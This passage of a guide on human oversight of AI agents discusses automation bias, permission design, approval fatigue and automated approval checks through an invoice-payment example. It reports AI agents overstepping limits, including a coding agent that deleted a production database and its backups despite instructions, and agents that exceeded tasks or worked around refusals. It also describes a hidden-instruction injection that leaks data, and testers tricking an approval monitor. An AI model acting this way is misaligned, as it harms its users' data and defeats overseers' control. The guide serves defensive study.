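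Making someone accountable does not reliably make them check. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Entering the manager's name in a register also imposes accountability, so a company should not count on it to improve the manager's checking.

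### Explanations and deciding first

An owner might naturally ask the agent to show its evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

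The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They were more likely to accept the system's advice, good or bad, when a source seemed to support it. When a physician was wrong and the system was right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support the system's answer, but in only eight of 23 (35%) if at least one did.

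The fall from 92% to 35% rests on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing sources. The physicians also judged the sources after seeing the answer, so those already persuaded by a wrong answer may have judged its sources generously. Still, the system was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found support for its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Missing support was therefore a reason to suspect an answer, but physicians still needed to check answers that appeared to have it.

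Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can concern the right disease without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. The invoice agent could easily cite a similarly inadequate source by attaching a purchase order to a payment request with a new bank account. The order may be genuine and match the invoice exactly, but it does not show who owns the account.

Information about a system's quality may not help much either. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for a blood cancer, first using results from a simulated clinical trial and then with a model's predictions for the individual patient. When the predictions conflicted with the trial results, most physicians moved to the treatment the model favoured, often before seeing how its makers had trained and validated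 it. After reading that information, they rated the model as more reliable but were largely unable to describe how it had been validated. Hussain and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct.

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which make a person think a problem through before relying on the machine. The idea is sensible, but the evidence here is incomplete. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study decided first, and they still gave up 23 correct answers. The study had no comparison group that saw the system's answer first, so we can't tell how many more answers would have gone wrong that way. The physicians in Hussain and colleagues' study also made a choice from the trial results before seeing the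 model's predictions.

Even if deciding first changes no one's mind, it leaves a record of what the person thought without the machine. If the manager changes 15 decisions in a month after seeing the agent's proposals, a colleague can check how many of those changes were for the worse. Deciding first also gives the manager some of the practice that Bainbridge feared operators would lose.

### A second person, rotation and breaks

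Two people watching the same agent may be no better than one. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, though both members were responsible for monitoring. Skitka had reason to expect this, since people often make less effort when they share a task. A second approver for large payments could therefore add little if both people look at the same screen and each relies on the other. Having one phone the supplier while the other checks the delivery would at least bring in separate evidence.

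The evidence for rotation and breaks is mostly indirect. All the students in Skitka's first experiment had a five-minute break halfway through, so it shows that the bias can survive a break but not whether breaks help. Rest may well slow the decline in attention over a long run of approvals, but it doesn't remove competing tasks, such as a manager's monthly accounts. Rotation also means that each new person knows less about where the agent fails. It makes most sense when people rotate into doing the work by hand, since that maintains the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

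### What a duty to be aware can achieve

Skitka's second experiment comes close to testing Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias. Students who learned about the bias followed fewer wrong directives, so the requirement is worth having.

But those students still followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals whose AI took account of gender and nationality knew that it did, yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

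The duty also covers only over-reliance on the system. Much of what the Joint Research Centre found was the opposite error, in which recruiters threw out a fair ranking to hire people with a similar background. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argue that the Act should require tests of human oversight, which could reveal both problems. Until it does, deployers still have a reason to train people against both, because Article 26 requires overseers to be competent.

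### A training plan for the invoice manager

The company's test run on last month's invoices supplies most of the material the manager needs. Four and a half hours before launch would cover three exercises:

- Half an hour on the two kinds of error, with a duplicate invoice and a mismatched bank account as examples, and how to avoid each error. This follows the one form of training that reduced wrong acceptance in Skitka's experiment. A general AI course may still be useful for complying with Article 4, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that the company shouldn't rely on it to prevent wrong approvals.
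- Three hours of practice in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone. The manager judges 60 proposals, ten faulty and 50 sound, and learns the right answer after each, as Marvin's users did. The trainer counts the sound payments the manager holds as well as the faults the manager catches. The manager should know that real faults are much rarer than one in six.
- An hour on supporting documents. For each of 15 payment requests, the manager states which facts the attached documents establish and which they leave open. Chanda and colleagues' results are the reason for this exercise, though nobody has shown that it works.

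After launch, the software hides the agent's proposal for 20 of the 120 new-account invoices each month until the manager has recorded a decision and the evidence for it. The manager records the evidence because the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues misremembered theirs. The manager also processes ten invoices a month by hand, including a part delivery or a credit note, to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. If hiding the proposal adds two minutes to each of the 20 decisions and processing an invoice by hand takes six minutes, the two exercises take an hour and 40 minutes a month.

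The manager should set aside sessions for checking payments, and should not read email or work on the monthly accounts during them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review supports removing this competing work but doesn't establish how long a session should be. Half an hour is a reasonable starting point that the manager can adjust.

Training is unlikely to help the owner catch the duplicate invoice that the agent never flags, since nothing Skitka tried reduced errors of omission. The company should instead have the payment system compare each new invoice with those already paid and hold any likely duplicate, whether or not the agent has flagged it.

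## Setting the agent's permissions and approval points

Having the payment system hold likely duplicate invoices works because no one has to notice them. The manager can settle many other questions the same way, before the agent acts. UT Austin teaches students to ask, about any permission system, what the agent can touch and when it must ask a person first. The answers sort the agent's possible actions into those it can never take, those it may take alone and those that need a person's approval.

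According to IMDA, Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request before letting an agent handle them. It scored them on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of them. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The scoring is sensible, but a password reset may be a poor example of a reversible action, because resetting the password again does not undo what an intruder did with it.

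Suppose that after a successful first month, the company considers letting the invoice agent release some payments itself. The manager might sort the agent's actions as follows.

| Never | Alone | Only with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a supplier's bank details | Read invoices, orders and supplier records | Pay into an account that is new or changed within the past year |
| Send email | Compare invoices with orders and deliveries | Pay more than a set amount |
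| Pay an account that isn't on the supplier's record | Pay any other invoice that matches its order and delivery | Pay an amount that differs from the order |

The payment system should refuse anything not in the table. IMDA recommends the same default when an agent attempts a new kind of action or cannot reach the person who approves its requests.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

The manager could write this whole table into the agent's instructions in ten minutes, but that would not be enough, because the agent might not follow them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent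 Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

The agent also had an access token with broad permissions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the hosting company's software let one call erase the live data and the backups without confirmation. PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, emphasized these systems more than the agent's decision. He was right to, because a token that worked only in the test environment would have protected the database whatever the agent decided.

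Instructions do have a large effect. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with requests designed to make it break a company's rules, such as a $500 limit on each transfer. When the agent could not see the rules, it broke them in over 98% of these tests. With the rules in its prompt, it still broke them in 13% to 15%, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. An agent would receive far fewer requests designed to break the rules in an ordinary month, but it could still receive some, such as a fraudulent invoice.

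In every violation in these tests, the agent used a tool it was allowed to use. Taking tools away would therefore not have been enough. An invoice agent needs its payment tool, so the payment system has to check the amount and recipient of each payment the agent makes.

The same instructions can also affect different models in opposite ways. *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested models on responding to security incidents, found that a written policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The invoice agent might therefore stop following an instruction after the vendor changes the model.

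Sometimes an agent breaks a rule because it lacks the facts needed to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents that could not see the relevant facts broke the rules in 95.3% of risky cases. Adding the rules to their prompts, but not the facts, reduced this to 40.7%. Similarly, telling the invoice agent not to pay suppliers in a legal dispute does little good if the agent can't see the list of disputes.

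An agent can lose a limit that someone states only in conversation. Claude Code, a coding agent, may drop the message that stated the limit when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends an enforced rule for any limit that has to last.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that the systems usually let people write policies in ordinary language. Wang, Li and Tian write that relying on the model to follow such a policy is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", which is too harsh given how much the instructions helped in Shang and colleagues' tests. But *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such reliance "Pretty Please" enforcement and rightly advises against it wherever a hard mechanism is available.

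In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) turned written policies into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each of the agent's tool calls without consulting a model. The gate relies only on what the user said and what the tools returned, never on the agent's own claims. In simulated customer service with the gate in place, the share of record-changing calls that broke the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. The agent used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have broken fewer rules without the gate. The airline's starting figure also drops to 36.8% if the rule about customer confirmation is read as letting one confirmation cover several changes.

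Software enforces the rules it is given, even when they are wrong. Yu and colleagues used a model to draft their rules, and one draft blocked every tool, including the ones for verifying the customer's identity, until the agent had verified that identity. Automatic checks left only ten of the airline's 79 draft rules in use. In another setting, a rule passed these checks, but when the researchers applied it to records of past work, they found it would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

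The manager can do the same with last month's 2,000 invoices before enforcing the table. If the rule about amounts that differ from the order would have stopped 70 valid invoices because they included ordinary delivery charges, the manager could allow a difference of up to €20.

A rule can also be too easy to get around. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule blocking one form of a command may miss the same command written another way. A rule against payments over €10,000 has a similar weakness if the agent can make two payments of €6,000. The limit should apply to the total for each invoice and supplier.

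Instructions are still useful for matters no rule can cover, such as how to describe an unclear invoice to the clerk. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where fixed rules can't define the risk, but recommends more monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable.

### Where the agent should stop for approval

IMDA suggests four kinds of action that should require a person's approval:

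- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Atypical actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

For the invoice agent, an atypical payment might be one three times a supplier's usual bill. The criterion for irreversible actions is harder to use because it covers every payment the agent makes. If the agent asked for approval each time, the manager would again have 2,000 requests a month and 36 seconds for each. The criteria are useful for finding possible approval points, but the manager still has to choose among them.

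CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, varies what needs approval and how long an approval lasts. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a command can last for the whole project. Users can relax the defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems or passwords. CodeBuddy can also ask again about a command the user has already allowed if a later version looks suspicious.

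That last feature matters because permissions tend to grow. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" expands an agent's permissions, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow them again. The manager could make every standing approval expire after three months, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

An agent product may not let its owner choose permissions and approval points. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests and automatic review by a model, which they could not see into or control much. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. A company buying an invoice agent should therefore check that its own payment system can enforce the limits it wants.

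### What happened when people wrote their own rules

In theory, an owner who writes rules in advance has stronger control than one who decides each case under time pressure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for what the user had asked and seven that went beyond it. For example, it booked the requested ride to the airport, but also tried to buy a lounge pass and read the user's bank transactions.

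One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

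After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The explanation lies mostly in the rules they chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only ten were "allow". The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions in total:

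| Rule | Overreaching actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after a person approved them | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, people in this group said yes 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

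Part of that gap could come from who received the requests. People who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it, and they might have been the most likely to refuse. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, since the total includes everything their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already made the important decisions. The study did not test that, and participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

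Other limits of the study also call for caution. The day was simulated, nobody's own money was at stake, and some participants may have been happy for the assistant to phone the airport unasked. Yan also recruited more people for the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. The gap was similar in the original sample, at 25 points, but that sample had only 16 rule writers.

The most useful finding for an owner is that an "ask" rule leaves the decision to whoever answers the request, even though it may feel like the cautious option. The "never" rules stopped every overreaching action they covered, but their categories were so broad that they also stopped 11 necessary ones. "Never spend money", for example, rules out the airport ride as well as the lounge pass.

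But broad categories can't fully explain the preference for "ask". Both actions involving private information went beyond the request, so "never" would not have blocked anything requested, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". When they wrote the rule, they could not have known that the actions would do so. By contrast, the finance manager has a month of test results showing which payments go wrong, and can use them to write narrower rules based on the amount, the supplier and the age of the account.

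A good test of each "ask" rule is whether the manager can say in advance what would make them refuse. They might refuse a supplier's new bank account, for example, if the bank's name check fails or the supplier doesn't confirm the change. If they can't think of a reason to refuse, asking them is unlikely to prevent much, and it would be more honest to use "allow" with a low limit or "never".

Professionals seem more ready to rule out some permissions entirely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear limits. About 62% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 23% would never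 allow deletion, perhaps because the risk depends on whether they can restore what the agent deletes. One interviewee relied on backups for this.

People don't always keep to the limits they set for an agent. In Yan's study, participants said that the assistant should never take certain actions, but when it later asked about 56 of these actions, they approved 24. An owner who is sure that the agent should never take an action should have IT block it before the agent asks, while the decision is still easy.

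The practitioners also described agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another method. Similarly, if the manager refused to let the invoice agent pay a new account, the agent could propose paying the same false invoice to an old one. The refusal should therefore block the invoice as well as the payment.

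Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals, for example by offering to allow all messages to a recipient if the user has always approved them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and a third of its respondents said they had become less careful over time. Yan's proposal is reasonable if the software only suggests the rule and the manager checks a few earlier approvals against evidence from outside the agent before accepting it.

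### When a review is worth its cost

The manager still has to choose the amount above which the agent must ask. A review is worth its cost when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

error probability × unrecoverable loss × catch rate > cost of review

The unrecoverable loss is the amount the company could not get back if a faulty payment went out. Suppose that 0.5% of payments are faulty, the manager catches 70% of the faults, and two minutes of the manager's time cost €2. Reviewing a payment then saves an average of 0.35% (0.005 × 0.7) of the unrecoverable loss, so that loss must exceed about €571 (€2 / 0.0035) to justify the review. If the company usually recovers half of any faulty payment, review is justified for payments above about €1,143.

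The loss above which approval is worth its cost depends heavily on how well people judge individual requests. If the manager catches only 14% of the faults, the loss from each fault must exceed about €2,857. The threshold also depends on the type of invoice, because in the company's test, eight of the ten faults were among the 120 invoices with new bank accounts.

| Invoices | Error rate | Threshold at a 70% catch rate | Threshold at a 14% catch rate |
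|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.5% | €571 | €2,857 |
| 120 with a new bank account | 6.7% | €43 | €214 |
| The other 1,880 | 0.1% | €2,686 | €13,429 |

A single limit for all payments would therefore be a poor choice. The manager should review nearly every payment to a new account, and could let the agent pay established accounts up to about €2,700. But the €2,700 figure is based on only two faults. If a typical month had six, the threshold would fall to about €900, so €1,000 might be a sensible limit until the company has several months of data.

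A low catch rate raises the payment size at which review is worth its cost, but it doesn't make the payments safer. A €2,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of being faulty has an expected loss of €10. Review that catches 14% of faulty payments prevents only €1.40 of that loss, which is less than the review costs, and leaves the other €8.60. The manager should look for a better check, or reduce what the agent can pay, before deciding that review is unnecessary.

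The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the manager wrongly holds 5% of sound payments and each delay costs €10 in phone calls and annoyed suppliers, the average review costs about 50 cents more, and the first threshold rises from €571 to about €714. The formula also assumes a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as the number of requests grows. Some harms also can't sensibly be priced. For example, the company should not use its own estimated losses from an unfair rejection to decide whether a recruiter reads a rejected applicant's CV.

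The formula's most serious problem for payments is that it treats each one separately. A dishonest supplier could split a false claim for €20,000 into 40 invoices of €500, each below the €571 threshold. If the agent accepts the first invoice, it will probably accept the others, so accepting the first puts the full €20,000 at risk.

A limit on totals deals with this better than more reviews would. Before each payroll run, for example, Terminal 3 caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The finance manager could have the payment system hold further payments to a supplier once unreviewed payments to that supplier reach €2,000 in a month. The dishonest supplier would then receive four payments before the fifth needed approval.

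## Judging a request for approval

That fifth payment would reach the manager as a request to pay €500 to a supplier on file, for an invoice that matches its order. On its own, it would look as sound as the first four. The manager would see a reason to question it only by checking past payments and finding four of the same amount to the same supplier within the month.

An approval prompt usually shows only the agent's next step. A person can read it carefully and still decide wrongly, because something that happened earlier may make the step unacceptable.

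### A permitted action that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits the invoice agent well. The manager's rules bar the agent from sending email. Suppose the manager makes an exception for the annual audit and lets the agent email the external auditor, but only with summary totals. The individual invoices, which show suppliers' bank details, must not leave the company. The agent then takes four steps.

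| Step | What the agent does | Why the step looks fine on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the year's invoices | This is its job |
| 2 | Reads a supplier's note, which contains a hidden instruction to include full details | It may read anything suppliers send |
| 3 | Copies the invoice rows into a file called report.csv | The file stays inside the company |
| 4 | Asks to email report.csv to the auditor | The auditor is an approved recipient |

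The email would send the auditor what the manager said must stay inside. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier events. An email to an unapproved address would be a local violation, which is visible in the request itself.

To judge the request, the manager has to know the original restriction, the exact action, its effect and the steps that led to it. The restriction should appear in the manager's own words, because by then the manager may remember only that emailing the auditor is allowed. The request should show the tool, file and recipient that the software will actually use, taken from the system's records rather than from the agent's description ("Send audit summary"). If any of these changes after the manager has looked, the software should check again.

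The effect of an action can be hard to see even in an exact description. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that normally deletes old build files and recompiles a program. If a file in the project redefines "clean", the same command deletes the source code and its history. Someone who reads only the command can't tell which will happen. In accounts, a request to "release payment batch 14" has the same problem if it doesn't list what the batch contains.

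Wu, Chen and colleagues tested software that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports what changed to an AI approver, which then decides whether to allow the command. They used 102 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one that looked the same. Without the report, the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With it, the approver blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks and 84.3% of the harmful ones. A person who sees only the text of a command is missing the same facts as the AI approver without the report. Software can't test a payment by moving real money, but it can at least list every account and amount in the batch.

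For the earlier steps, Hossain and colleagues built a recorder that tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of everything that went into it, so report.csv carries the history of the invoice rows whatever its name suggests. To be cautious, the recorder applies this rule without checking whether the agent actually copied each input. The history alone can't show whether report.csv is a proper file of totals, because such a file would come from the same invoices. The software or the manager also has to look at how the agent made the file.

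Above the buttons, the reviewer then sees a single statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement and must decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

### How much better information helps

Hossain and colleagues tested this design on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each used one of four versions of the approval screen and judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

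| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Also the original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

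Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the organised version cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% credible interval: a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). The main reason to show the history is to help reviewers catch violations that depend on how several steps relate. Disappointingly, reviewers approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with each version.

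The organised version also doubled the time per decision compared with the short description, and raised refusals of legitimate requests from 10 in 120 to 17 in 120. Some of the gain in safety could therefore come from people becoming more suspicious in general.

These volunteers made only a dozen decisions each, and half the requests were malicious, so the study shows roughly what people can do while they are alert and finding trouble regularly. The finance manager would find trouble far less often, because the agent is right 199 times in 200.

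### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention caused by answering too many requests. The largest body of evidence on it comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly every request were sound. The contrast with plans is more informative, although people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach. A plan sets out the whole task while the person still has opinions about it, and plans need review far less often than individual requests. The manager could usefully ask the agent for a plan before it prepares the audit file. But approving a good plan wouldn't have stopped the hidden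 instruction, which reached the agent later.

Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' decline may be due to selection, if those who reached 50 prompts were people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

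The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer with a live database at stake would probably look harder. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. The study is much better evidence that people paid to do a job can approve something obviously dangerous when it arrives among dozens of routine prompts than it is a guide to how many faulty payments the finance manager would catch.

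Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The same article promotes the new default by reporting that business customers who use the check ship about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic chose the comparison. The article also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the check in this study, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

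Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence also has weaknesses, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own approval mode. People with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand.

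Independent surveys also suggest that attention is uneven. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents thought they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected ones. That is a reasonable way to divide attention, but it would not help with the auditor's email, which is expected and routine.

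Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Knowing the risks evidently doesn't prevent careless approval, though it probably doesn't cause it.

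### What happened when agents damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through what users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both. One prompt was for running a setup script with an ordinary name, and approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

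The 80 reports of automatic approval show how people respond to a system that asks too often. They are not evidence that people misjudge individual requests, because these users approved requests without judging them. Anthropic found something similar in its own data, where a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Many users, then, are likely to switch prompts off rather than answer fifty of them, so a company that makes its agent ask about everything may end up with less oversight than one that makes it ask about a few things.

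The reports can't show how often any of this happens, because people publish them when something goes wrong, not when everything works. They include 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The user was seldom the only cause. Failures of the software around the model contributed to the problems in 218 reports and the model's mistakes to those in 168, and many reports involved more than one cause.

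### Three faults in 600 requests

Suppose the finance manager spends all 20 hours judging 600 requests, three of which are faulty. Here is what would happen at the catch rates from the two experiments, with false alarms included where the researchers measured them.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Faulty requests that pass, of 3 | Sound requests stopped, of 597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2.9 | Not reported |
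| All testers | 13.6% | 2.6 | Not reported |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 2.5 | Not reported |
| Volunteers with a short description | 45.0% | 1.7 | 50 |
| Volunteers with exact details | 56.7% | 1.3 | 60 |
| Volunteers with a full log | 67.5% | 1.0 | 75 |
| Volunteers with the organised version | 75.8% | 0.7 | 85 |
| Automated check on the testers' commands | 89% | 0.3 | Not reported |

With the best screen, the manager would stop about 87 requests to catch two faulty ones. Even with the automated check, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the three faulty requests gets through (1 − 0.89³), if the check's misses are independent.

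Faults this rare are realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check by the AI developer OpenAI for its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of OpenAI's internal use, the check refused seven of 720 requests, about 1%. Some of those seven may have been harmless, and the check may have missed other requests that were harmful.

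The catch rates are much less likely to carry over, because none of them was measured on payments. The miss rate of Anthropic's check, for example, varied widely between tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested the check on deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people, and found that it missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all the actions in that study were edits to project files, which the check lets through by design, but it also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine.

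Ji and colleagues emphasise that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because their stress test used the hardest cases. Wu, Chen and colleagues later tested the same system with another company's model doing the checking. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran with no approval. The improvement is small, but the result may not hold for the product Anthropic ships, because that uses a different model for checking.

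A faulty invoice looks more like one of Ji and colleagues' ambiguous jobs than an obviously dangerous command, because the supplier is real and the amount is plausible but the account number is wrong. So the manager should not assume that an automated check will catch 89% of faulty payments, or that a person will catch only 13.6%.

### Replacing the prompts or keeping the person

The case for automating most approvals doesn't depend on any one of these figures. A model can check every request without getting bored, which saves people's attention for the few that need it. OpenAI's check refused seven of 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In manual mode, the user would have had to judge all 720. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts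 that such a check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

A person who approves hundreds of requests that an automated check has already passed adds little protection. In Anthropic's study, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers who saw those commands refused six of them.

Customers are already moving to automated approval, whether or not they have thought about it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

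The people who build these checks do not recommend removing the person entirely. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers tricked OpenAI's check into approving commands it should have stopped, and they warn against relying on it to guarantee security. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on hidden instructions. He also doubts that any version of the check could stop a malicious software package that an agent installs as part of a seemingly normal task.

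The manager should also be kept because they know better than any model what they meant by an instruction. When Anthropic examined the overreaching actions that its check had missed, it found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission for a drastic step the user hadn't mentioned. The finance manager can quickly answer a question like "Did you mean the auditor to have the individual invoices?"

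The manager can also use evidence that the check doesn't receive. Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not tool results, which is a sound precaution because hostile instructions hidden in those results can't influence it. But a payment check built the same way would receive the account number without the bank's reply that the name doesn't match, and it couldn't phone the supplier.

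For the agent that ranks job applicants, removing the recruiter could also make the rejections subject to the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions. A finance department has more freedom to automate.

The two arguments are mostly about different requests, so the company doesn't have to choose one policy for all of them. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the cases it can settle from the record and sending uncertain ones to people. In their tests, which had no human reviewers, one agent did something unauthorised in six of 120 malicious runs when software blocked both violations and uncertain cases, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. But when parts of the activity record were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the legitimate work completed to 76.7%. A person could approve the legitimate requests blocked for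 this reason, provided that the screen states what is missing.

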